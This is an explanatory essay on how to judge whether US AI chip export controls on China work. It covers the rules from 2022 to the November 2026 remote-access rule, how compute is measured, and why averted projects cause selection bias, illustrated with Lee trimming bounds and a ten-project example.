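# How to tell whether AI chip export controls work when stopped projects leave no trace

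## What the chip controls restrict and why their main effect is hard to see

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China through export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale or transfer of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, has revised them several times. They now cover chipmaking tools, the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and, since November 2026, computing power that Chinese firms rent from data centres in other countries. BIS said in a statement on the early rules that they were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture advanced chips critical for military advantage.

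When AI chip export controls work, they mostly prevent things from happening, such as a data centre being built or a company training as large a model as it wanted. This makes the controls hard to judge, because it is difficult to count data centres that were never built.

### The chips and how to count them

The AI models behind chatbots consist of billions or trillions of numbers, which engineers adjust again and again during training until the model's output improves. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition, and graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar AI chips do huge quantities of it in parallel. Suppose, for example, that a training run takes 10^26 arithmetic operations. The H100, a data-centre chip that the California company Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years. Twenty thousand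 of them would need about two months at peak speed, and longer in practice because no cluster sustains that speed. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so the links between them and the memory attached to them are nearly as important as their arithmetic speed.

The computing power, or compute, used to train leading AI models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. At that pace, after one year a company that started level with the leaders and bought no new chips would have a fifth of the compute needed for a leading training run. Companies also need chips to run finished models for their users, which the institute expects to take up to two-thirds of all compute in 2026.

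Very few firms make the hardware. Nvidia is the dominant designer, followed by AMD, Google and Amazon. Almost all of them depend on one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, which has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge chipmaking capacity. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the high-bandwidth memory the chips use. The US can control chips made in Taiwan because its "foreign direct product" rules extend US jurisdiction to goods that foreign firms make with US technology, software or equipment. China's best-known alternative is Huawei's Ascend line.

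Chips differ a good deal in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), which express each chip's peak arithmetic speed as a multiple of one H100's. The conversion can use total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US rules. TPP is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each number. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, so dividing another chip's TPP by 15,832 gives its H100e. The TPP figures below come from *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary in the National Law Review.

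| Chip | Approximate TPP | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 |

The unit is crude because it ignores memory and software. The H200 counts the same as the H100, although it has more and faster memory. The unit also understates the usefulness of the H20, which Nvidia built for China with fewer processing cores but fast memory. That memory makes the H20 better suited to running models than its arithmetic speed would suggest.

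### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS released the first of these controls on 7 October 2022, and it took effect in stages over the next two weeks. As Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* describes it, the rule restricted supplies for supercomputers and advanced chip factories in China, and barred Americans from helping such factories even with goods outside US jurisdiction. It also covered Nvidia's two best chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower links between chips put them just under the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used H800s for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

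In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which built on the 2022 rule. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the main change was to replace the link speed test with one based on performance density, roughly how much processing a chip packs into its area. The revision also extended the licence requirement to some 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from going through third countries. From 17 November 2023, the requirement also applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS had to restate this last point on 31 May 2026 because the withdrawal of a later rule had put it in doubt. Nvidia responded to the 2023 revision with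 the H20 chip.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. It exempted 18 partner countries, gave most of the world quotas of computing power, and kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. It would also have limited Chinese use of foreign cloud services. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* noted at the time that exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

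In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which halted sales of a chip the company had designed to comply with the export controls. In August, BIS approved sales again on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Chinese authorities then raised security concerns about the chip.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is just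 under the TPP limit, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, are far over it. The official text in the Federal Register (2026) also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity that goes to customers in the United States. BIS approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, though approved chips may not have been delivered.

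The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its latest rule in a release dated 15 November 2026, filed the text on 16 November and put it into force on publication three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does two main things.

The US interim final rule on remote GPU access requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to a "significant volume" of compute. The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), which National Law Review translates into 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centres count together towards the threshold. An operator that already serves Chinese customers above the threshold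 has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that sellers will pass them on to China. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

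The rule requires no licence for compute used only for a commercial recommender system, the software that picks which videos or products a user sees. As National Law Review interprets it, the rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, so a Chinese firm may still rent them there.

The start date of the restriction on renting computing capacity is disputed, which complicates comparisons of the periods before and after it. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main user is a Chinese company. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. Whichever position is legally correct, companies rented openly for three years and BIS did not stop them, so November 2026 is the relevant date for judging the restriction's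 effects.

### Four routes to compute

Chinese firms obtain compute by four routes, and every estimate of China's total depends on where the analyst draws the lines between them.

- **Legal purchase** means buying US chips that the rules allow, either because a chip falls below the threshold, as the H20 did until April 2025, or under a licence, as with the H200 now.
- **Domestic chips** are those that Chinese companies design, chiefly Huawei's. Foreign foundries have made some of them, and the November rule narrows that option. It is simplest to sort chips by designer, so that a Chinese design from a factory abroad still counts as domestic.
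- **Smuggling** is the physical movement of restricted chips into China in breach of the rules. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, its co-founder among them, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China.
- **Remote access** is the use, over a network, of chips in data centres outside China. It supplies roughly a fifth of China's compute by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

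Smuggling and remote access can look identical in trade statistics, because both can begin as a lawful shipment to Southeast Asia. US authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted chips into China, which would be smuggling. Renting out the same chips from a data center in Malaysia would be remote access.

Demand also shifts to other routes when a rule changes. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. A drop in legal purchases is therefore weak evidence by itself that the controls work.

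### Projects that do not happen

An averted project is one that would have gone ahead without the controls and did not because of them. Proving that the controls stopped a project is as necessary as proving that it stopped. In early March 2026, Nvidia reportedly halted H200 production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. A Chinese company that went without H200s that month despite having a US licence was waiting for its own government. It is not obvious whether that shortage should count as an effect of the controls. Beijing's reluctance may itself be a reaction to years of American controls, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance in technology.

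Averted projects come in three kinds, and the evidence differs sharply between them.

The controls stop some projects before anyone plans them. A start-up in Hangzhou that knows it cannot buy 50,000 Blackwell chips does not draw up plans for a cluster of them, ask a bank for a loan or apply for a power connection, so there is no name, date or size to record. The only trace is that China has fewer chips or large training runs in total than one would expect given its money and engineers, and someone has to estimate the expected number.

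Other projects are planned and then dropped, leaving records such as licence applications, leases, loan agreements, building permits and sometimes news reports. ChinaTalk gives two examples. Oracle, the US cloud company, cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese internet company Tencent in early November 2026, after US officials expressed concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without action. Such records are the closest thing to direct evidence, but they can mislead. A company may apply for more chips than it would ever install, or get its compute elsewhere after a refusal. Many of the records are also private. The public knows of the ByteDance and Alibaba applications only because a House committee released the licensing data.

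The remaining projects are displaced, meaning they still begin, but smaller, later, in another country or on other chips. Singh, citing Nikkei Asia, reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and is aiming for 2027. The effect of the controls is the difference between V5 and the model DeepSeek would have trained on Nvidia hardware, perhaps a year earlier or several times larger. That other model will leave no record, so if V5 appears, an observer may well count it as a failure of the controls. ChinaTalk tries to express this kind of effect as a delay. If China reaches in June a level of compute it would otherwise have reached in March, the rule has delayed it by three months.

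That "otherwise" is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the controls, and there is more than one to choose from. ChinaTalk compares the November 2026 rule with a world in which BIS had not issued it but kept everything else in place. Judging the whole policy requires a comparison with a world that had no chip controls after 2022, where Nvidia would have kept selling its best chips to China and Huawei might have had less reason to hurry. Someone who thinks the January 2025 rule should have taken effect could use that as the baseline and conclude that the actual policy has left China with more compute than it would have had otherwise. The same stock of Chinese chips can support all three judgements, so anyone evaluating a claim that the controls are working or have failed has to ask what the controls are being compared with and how one would know what would have happened in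 that case.

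## Why judging only the projects that went ahead misleads

Chinese companies have built a lot since 2022, and the easiest way to judge the export controls is to look only at what they have built, ignoring what they would have built without the controls. DeepSeek's R1 model rivalled the best American systems at a fraction of the training cost, and Chinese open models account for nearly 30% of the world's open-source AI use, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, an essay that defends the controls. Critics cite the same models as a sign that the controls achieve little.

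A list of completed AI models includes only those from companies that found enough chips to make them. Companies that did not are missing, and the list would look equally impressive whether there were two of them or two hundred. Judging export controls by this list introduces selection bias, which arises when the cases one can observe differ systematically from those one cannot.

### Ten projects, five of which never start

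Suppose that ten Chinese companies would each build an AI data centre if there were no export controls. Five of the projects are strong, with rich owners and customers waiting, and would each supply 80 units of useful computing. The other five would barely pay for themselves and would each supply 50 units.

Then the United States introduces the controls. Chips become scarcer and more expensive, so the five marginal companies drop their plans. The five strong companies go ahead with slower chips and end up with 75 each.

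| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Five strong projects | 80 each | 75 each |
| Five marginal projects | 50 each | never start |
| Average of the projects that exist | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 650 | 375 |

The controls have cut the total score by 42% and made each surviving project worse than it would have been. The average score has still risen by 10 points, because the marginal projects, which had low scores, dropped out. Losing them lifts the average from 65 to 80, and the damage to the strong projects pulls it back to 75. An observer who sees only the finished data centres may well conclude from the higher average that the controls backfired.

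The bias can also run the other way. If the controls had stopped the five strong projects and left the marginal ones alone, the average would have fallen from 65 to 50, and the observer would have thought that the controls damage surviving projects, even though they had not affected any of them. Either pattern is plausible in China. A rich company can rent chips abroad or outbid others for scarce ones, so the controls may stop weak projects first. But the November 2026 rule on rented compute applies only above a threshold, so it affects only large projects.

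Professional researchers make this mistake too. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (2019) reports that 46.7% of the experimental articles it checked in political science journals from 2012 to 2014 had a problem of this kind, for example because researchers dropped participants based on something measured after the experiment began. *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy* (Nooruddin, 2002) similarly criticizes research that looks only at the sanctions governments imposed.

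Companies also consider the controls when deciding whether to start a project, which can make strict rules look especially weak. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) describes this effect for military threats. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had counted 34 successes in 58 crises where one state threatened another to protect a third. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same history, accepted only ten of the cases as genuine, and found at most two successes among them. Fearon explains that a state which expects firm resistance usually does not start a crisis. States that start one anyway are unusually determined, so the most credible threats in the record tend to fail. Chip rules could mislead in the same way. Under a stricter rule, the companies that still build are more determined or better connected, so the rule seems to matter less if one looks only at them.

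### Whether projects start and how well they do

In the example, the controls stop five projects from starting and take five points off each of the five that start anyway. The first is the starting effect, which economists call the extensive margin, and the second is the scale effect, or intensive margin. The starting effect accounts for 250 of the 275 points lost (five projects at 50 points each), and the scale effect for only 25 (five projects at 5 points each). Someone who studies only the data centres that went ahead can find at most those 25 points.

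The two effects give different percentages because they answer different questions. If each project that never started counts as zero, the total changes by −42%. For the projects that start either way, the change is from 80 to 75, or about −6%. The statistics paper *Logs with zeros* (2022) sets out both quantities and warns against a popular shortcut. Researchers who want a percentage often take logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, they first add one to every value. The result then depends on the unit. For the ten projects, the shortcut gives an average change of about −2.0 if the scores are in points and −3.1 if they are in tenths of a point, although the data centres are the same. Switching from H100-equivalents to total processing performance would multiply every figure by 15,832 and shift the result much further.

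To separate the effects, statisticians write down what would happen to each project with and without controls. Let S(0) be 1 if the project would start without controls and 0 if it would not, and let S(1) be the same with controls. Let Y(0) and Y(1) be the project's scores without and with controls. These four quantities are called potential outcomes because each project faces only one of the two conditions, so nobody can observe all four.

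For a strong project in the example, S(0) = S(1) = 1, Y(0) = 80 and Y(1) = 75, so the effect of the controls on its score is Y(1) − Y(0) = −5. For a marginal project, S(1) = 0 and there is no Y(1), because a data centre that nobody built has no speed. China lost 50 points because the project disappeared, but one cannot say how much worse the controls made the project.

Every conceivable project belongs to one of four types.

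| Type | S(0) | S(1) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts either way | 1 | 1 | A strong project, with slower chips |
| Averted | 1 | 0 | A marginal project |
| Called into being by the controls | 0 | 1 | A Chinese chip that sells only because Nvidia's cannot |
| Never starts | 0 | 0 | A data centre that nobody would finance in either world |

Some projects go ahead with or without export controls. Without controls, we also see the projects that controls would have stopped, and with controls, we also see those that exist only because of the controls. Comparing average outcomes with and without controls therefore compares two different groups of projects.

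Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients die during a trial. Quality of life a year after treatment exists only for patients who are still alive, and if the treatment affects survival, the survivors in the two arms are different kinds of people. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out that the difference in their quality of life need not be a causal effect in either group. The effect is defined only for patients who would survive under both treatments. Even a randomised trial cannot identify these patients, because it shows how many patients survive under each treatment but not whether a given patient would have survived under the other.

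### What one can recover without seeing the missing projects

The economist David Lee ran into this problem when he studied the Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. The US Department of Labor had funded an experiment that randomly chose which applicants could enrol. Four years later, about 61% of those who could enrol had a job, and therefore a recorded wage, compared with about 57% of the control group. The programme had apparently brought some people into work who would otherwise not have had a job, so comparing the two groups' average wages would have mixed any effect on pay with the change in who was working.

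*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) estimates that about 6.8% of the workers in the training group were in the wage data only because of the programme. Nobody can tell which ones, so Lee calculated the largest and smallest wage effects consistent with the data. Removing the lowest-paid 6.8% of the training group and comparing the rest with the control group gives the largest effect, and removing the highest-paid 6.8% instead gives the smallest. This puts the effect on wages between about −2% and +9%. An older method, which fills in every missing wage with the highest or lowest plausible value, had given a range from −75% to +80%.

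To apply the method to the ten projects, suppose a lottery has exempted ten comparable companies from the export controls, giving the evaluator a control group. All ten exempt companies build data centres, five scoring 80 and five scoring 50. Of the ten companies under the controls, five build, and each scores 75. The evaluator does not know which exempt companies correspond to the five that built under the controls.

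The share of the exempt projects that the controls would have stopped is

p = (share starting without controls − share starting with controls) ÷ share starting without controls = (100% − 50%) ÷ 100% = 50%.

Half of the exempt projects therefore have to go before the comparison is fair. In the Job Corps the programme added cases to the training group, so Lee trimmed that group. Here the controls remove cases, so the evaluator trims the control group. There are two extreme possibilities:

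- If the controls would have stopped the five weakest projects, the rest of the control group averages 80, and the effect on projects that start either way is 75 − 80 = −5.
- If they would have stopped the five strongest, the rest averages 50, and the effect is 75 − 50 = +25.

The true effect is between −5 and +25. In the example it is −5, the bottom of that range, while the crude comparison of averages gives +10. Lee proved that no narrower range is possible with the same data and assumptions.

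The range includes both harm and benefit, but it rules out the claim that the controls reduced each surviving project by 10 points. It covers only the scale effect. The evaluator can find the total loss without trimming by comparing the control group's total of 650 with 375 under the controls, a 42% loss. The range widens as the controls stop more projects, so the evaluator learns less from the surviving projects when the controls have a larger effect. The Job Corps changed employment by four percentage points, which left a narrow range, whereas chip controls that halved the number of projects would leave a very wide one.

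Information from before the controls can narrow the range. If the evaluator knew in advance which companies were strong, perhaps from their cash reserves and existing data centres, they could compare strong companies with strong ones and marginal companies with marginal ones. All the strong projects start in both groups, so nothing needs trimming and the effect on them is exactly −5. No marginal company builds under the controls, so the marginal companies have no "either way" projects to measure. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (Samii, Wang and Zhou, 2023) uses machine learning to do this with many characteristics at once. For Chinese AI companies, the characteristics would have to be measured before October 2022, because the controls may have changed anything measured later.

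### When controls cause projects to start

Lee's calculation assumes that the treatment pushes everyone in the same direction. For the ten projects, this means the controls may stop a project but never cause one to start. In a parallel example from Samii and colleagues, bounding the effect of a trade agreement on how many products a firm trades requires assuming that no firm stops exporting because of the agreement. According to Lee, the data on who started and how they did cannot test this kind of assumption.

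That assumption is doubtful for chips. In *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the restrictions pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic chips and tools they had previously avoided. Asia Society replies that Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency since 2014.

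Even a few such projects can put the true effect outside the bounds. Suppose we change the example so that only three of the five data centres under the controls belong to strong companies, and these score 65 each. The other two run on a new Chinese chip that nobody would have financed while Nvidia could sell freely, and they score 90 each. The five projects still average 75, so the calculation still gives bounds of −5 to +25. But the three strong companies would have scored 80 without controls, so the true effect on them is −15.

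*Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) constructs a similar case in which the treatment has no effect on people whose outcomes would be seen with or without it. Because a few people respond in the wrong direction, Lee's method gives a range of 0.02 to 1.46, which excludes the true effect of zero.

An evaluator can drop the assumption and still put bounds on the effect if enough of the possible projects start. Lee describes a method by Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin that works when the shares starting in the two groups add up to more than 100%. Suppose each group has 12 possible projects, the original ten and the two that depend on the new Chinese chip. Ten start without controls and five start with them, so the shares are 83% and 42%, which add up to 125%. Only two of the 12 fail to start without controls, so at most two of the five data centres under the controls can be newcomers, and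 at least three must be survivors. Comparing the worst three of the five with the best three of the ten gives −15, and comparing the best three with the worst three gives about +32. This range includes the true effect. But if each group has 20 possible projects, the shares add up to only 75% and the method gives no bounds. The method is hard to use because there is no agreed list of the AI projects that Chinese companies might have started.

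Samii and colleagues suggest the more practical option of letting the direction of the effect differ between kinds of project. The evaluator might assume that the controls can only stop data centres that need Nvidia chips and can only encourage companies that design Chinese ones, then calculate bounds for each group separately. This fails if projects of the same kind respond in opposite ways, as Chinese chip projects may. The ban on Nvidia's best chips gives them customers, but the restrictions on chipmaking tools make their products harder to manufacture, so some of these companies may exist because of the controls and others may have closed because of them.

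### Successes that nobody can see

So far the missing projects have mostly made the controls look weaker than they are, but they can also make the controls look stronger. Suppose three of the five marginal companies in the example move to Malaysia and build the same data centres there. An evaluator who counts only data centres in China would record a loss of 42%, but Chinese companies would have lost only 125 points out of 650, or 19%.

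Averted projects leave so little evidence that anyone can claim export controls stopped as many as they like. For example, CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* calls it possible, "perhaps even likely", that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips if the Biden administration had not blocked exports. Allen (2025) made the same claim in written testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The claim may be true. The CSIS report supports it with statements by Chinese executives, among them a Tencent vice-president who called the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources the most severe problem. These statements are good evidence that chips were scarce, but much weaker evidence that any company would have assembled a million of them in one place.

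AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that without the controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have acquired at least one extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest chip patterns, and could have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. The claim about the machine is easier to check because it concerns one buyer and one kind of equipment, and an order or a refused licence might have left a record. SMIC's eventual rank would have depended on many further steps.

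Research on military deterrence has dealt with this problem for decades, since a successful threat also leaves no visible event. In *Dancing in the Dark*, Sweijs and Bertolini (2023) compare it to the Sherlock Holmes story about a dog that did not bark, since a dog may be silent because there was no intruder or because it was asleep. They advise analysts to show that the other side had the motive, means and opportunity to act and held back after the threat, and then to give plausible reasons why it would have acted without the threat. For the million-chip cluster, that means naming a Chinese company that wanted one and showing that it could have paid for it and found the electricity. Analysts would also have to show that Nvidia would have had a million chips to sell to China while American customers were waiting for chips from the same production.

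Even careful writers make arguments that no event could disprove. Asia Society calls Chinese companies' switch to inferior chips or foreign rental "direct evidence" of the friction the controls were meant to cause. If the companies had found no chips at all, that would surely have counted as evidence too. When chips do get through, the essay treats this as a reason for stronger enforcement. Critics can make the same mistake by saying that the controls spurred Huawei if its output grows and were pointless if it does not. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that analysts swing between praising and condemning the controls because success has no defined measures.

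A claim of hidden success is worth taking seriously when it comes with a prediction that could turn out wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, forecasts that Huawei will supply only about 5%, 4% and 2% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 2026 and 2027, even if it produces 800,000, two million and four million AI chips in those years. If Huawei reaches 10% in 2027, the forecast is wrong. But a correct forecast would show only that Huawei is far behind, and a critic could reply that it would have been just as far behind without the controls.

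A useful prediction is therefore one whose result depends on whether the controls stop projects or make no difference. The November 2026 rule makes such a prediction possible because foreign data centres above its threshold need a licence if they serve Chinese customers, while smaller ones can mostly carry on as before. Someone who believes that the rule will stop large projects could write down now how far Chinese use of the larger data centres will fall by the end of 2027, compared with the smaller ones. If both change by about the same amount, that would be evidence against the claim. The prediction also has to include the combined total, because customers may spread their orders over several small data centres to stay below the threshold, which would make the rule look effective when they had lost nothing.

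## Deciding what success means before looking at results

A prediction about the export controls can be proved wrong only if someone has said what the controls are for, and American officials have given several answers. In September 2022, a month before the first chip rule, the US National Security Advisor said that the United States had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies and would now seek as large a lead as possible. The account comes from *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. An evaluator could check the older goal by counting generations, but no result could show that the newer goal was missed, because any lead, however small, might be the largest possible.

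Politicians also disagree about what the rules are for. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended a bill on chip licences in January 2026 by saying the future of warfare was at stake. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it and endorsed a post claiming it would weaken President Trump's position against China. Trump had pointed out that the United States would receive 25% of the money from H200 sales. Selling H200s to Alibaba is a failure by Mast's standard, but someone who cares more about revenue or bargaining power might call it a success.

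### Five aims and how each could fail

Most of the stated purposes fall under five aims. For each, an evaluator needs a unit, a comparison, a time horizon and a result that would count as failure. The entries below are examples, and a government could reasonably choose others, as long as it did so before seeing the data.

| Aim | Unit | Comparison | Horizon | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from the Chinese military | H100e available to the armed forces and their contractors | What they could get before October 2022 | 1–3 years | Military institutes get the chips they want as quickly as before |
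| Slow the most advanced AI models | Months by which the largest Chinese training run trails the largest US one | The lag one would expect without the controls | 1–3 years | The controls add less than three months |
| Keep a lead in total compute | US H100e divided by Chinese H100e, including rented chips | The ratio one would expect without the controls | Every year | The ratio is no higher |
| Hold back Chinese chipmaking | H100e that Chinese factories make in a year | The output one would expect without the controls | 5–10 years | Chinese factories make more |
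| Limit China's role as a supplier abroad | Chinese companies' share of AI chips in other countries | Similar countries with and without US licence rules | 5–10 years | The share grows faster where US chips need a licence |

Two of these aims can lead to different judgments of the same event. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* lists approvals for four companies that the Pentagon describes as linked to the Chinese military: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). Together they account for about 31% of the chips that BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026. If Nvidia and AMD delivered those chips, anyone who treats a listed company as part of the military would have to call the policy a failure. Someone concerned with the lead in total compute would instead compare the chips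 with the American stock, which is many times larger than all the approved shipments.

The military aim is also the hardest to judge from China's total compute. GAO gives modelling nuclear explosions as an example of military use, and a laboratory doing that may need few chips compared with a company training a chatbot. The controls could halve China's compute without affecting such a laboratory.

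Some of the aims conflict. A ban on Nvidia chips reduces the compute that Chinese companies have this year, but it also sends them to Huawei, whose extra revenue may help it make better chips later. The same ban could therefore succeed on the third aim in 2026 and fail on the fourth by 2032. Licence rules in Southeast Asia create a similar conflict, because customers there who cannot get American chips may buy Chinese ones.

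### One large cluster or the national total

The second and third aims differ more than they seem to. In the example of the ten projects, the controls cut China's total compute by 42% but the largest single project by only 6%. The five averted projects matter a great deal for total compute, but not for how large a model the best Chinese company can train.

Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow at CSIS, argued in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the largest project is what counts. He estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. In his view this threefold lead is not decisive, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one company to match the best American one. The largest American training cluster when he wrote, xAI's in Memphis, had about 100,000 chips, or about 2% of his estimate for China. A cluster of 500,000 would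 take about 11%.

Harithas judges the controls over two periods. In the near term, he thinks China can match American clusters by combining smuggled chips, chips that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, and domestic chips. He expects that by 2030 a single leading model will need millions of chips, more than these sources could supply.

His count overstates China's computing power by treating every chip as equal. Of the Chinese chips, 1.9 million are H20s and similar models and another 1.9 million are Huawei's, and a Chinese cluster would need more than 100,000 of them to match Memphis. But the count also leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would raise China's total.

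The licence data give some support to his main point. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia H200s for Tencent and a similar number of AMD chips for a Tencent subsidiary. If the AMD chips are all MI325Xs, the total is about 174,000 H100e, more than the number of chips in the Memphis cluster. A small addition to the national total could have given a single company a very large cluster. However, the records list the orders as not shipped, and Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 to China. Nvidia and AMD chips also use different software, so Tencent would have struggled to train one model on both.

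The first of two stronger objections is that companies also need chips to run finished models. If China gave most of its chips to one laboratory's training runs, it would have few left to serve customers at home or abroad. If the aim is to limit China as a supplier, its total chip supply matters more than the size of its largest cluster.

The other is that one company can't necessarily use all the chips in a country. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are rivals, and each wants its own chips. The Chinese government has a programme to pool computing power like electricity, with a target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) by 2025, but chips in different cities exchange results much more slowly than chips in one building. Harithas notes that Chinese developers reportedly already train models across several data centres, though he thinks the approach needs further breakthroughs.

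The largest cluster may be the better measure for the second aim, but it is harder to observe. Harithas expects China to hide large clusters at sites that already use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, and suggests that the United States may learn of major advances one to two years late. An evaluator can partly get around this by using the national total as a ceiling on cluster size. If a leading model needs more chips than China has, no Chinese company can train one, even in a hidden data centre. If it needs only 2% of them, the total doesn't rule this out, and the evaluator has to look for the cluster itself.

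### How BIS proposes to measure effectiveness

BIS has its own framework for judging export controls. Kevin Coyne, in *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*, a 2025 slide presentation, set it out as director of the bureau's Office of Technology Evaluation. The title refers to a 2018 law that requires federal agencies to list the questions, data and methods they use to develop evidence for policy. The framework has five steps:

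1. Establish whether the United States imposes the control alone or with other countries.
2. Identify the objective, which is either to limit access to a technology or to promote it.
3. Establish whether the review takes place before or after the rule takes effect.
4. Choose questions, then collect and analyse data to answer them.
5. Decide whether to introduce the control, revise it or leave it alone.

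The second step is too broad for chip controls. Denying chips to the military, slowing development of the best models and keeping a lead in total compute all count as "limiting access", so a reviewer could follow the framework correctly without saying which of these goals the rule was meant to achieve.

For rules already in force, Coyne lists questions in the fourth step about trade, production, economic effects and administration. None of them is directly about what would have happened without the rule, and the answers to most of them could not reveal a project that the rule prevented.

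| What BIS asks after a rule takes effect | What the answer could reveal about averted projects |
|---|---|
| Did legal trade with the restricted country end? | That purchases stopped, but not whether the buyers' projects did |
| How far did the rule limit smuggling and shipments through third countries? | Whether buyers found another route |
| What happened to the other country's production, research and investment? | Possibly a fall in investment, but also projects that the controls caused |
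| How did US market share, competitiveness and investment change? | Very little, since the answers concern American companies |
| Did industry understand the rule, and has enough time passed? | Nothing directly, though the second question guards against a hasty verdict |
| By how much did licence requests change? | Plans for chips that a buyer has not yet received |

The last question comes closest, because a licence application can list a buyer and a quantity before anyone builds anything. But a count of applications can mislead in several ways.

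When BIS first controls a chip, the number of licence applications starts at zero because no one needed a licence before. It can then only rise, even if the rule stops most projects. Later it may fall because sellers expect a refusal, buyers rent chips abroad or Nvidia designs a chip that needs no licence. Only some of these changes mean that a project has stopped. GAO also found that some companies had stopped doing business with customers they thought BIS might be concerned about. Such a customer may well have dropped a project without any application being filed.

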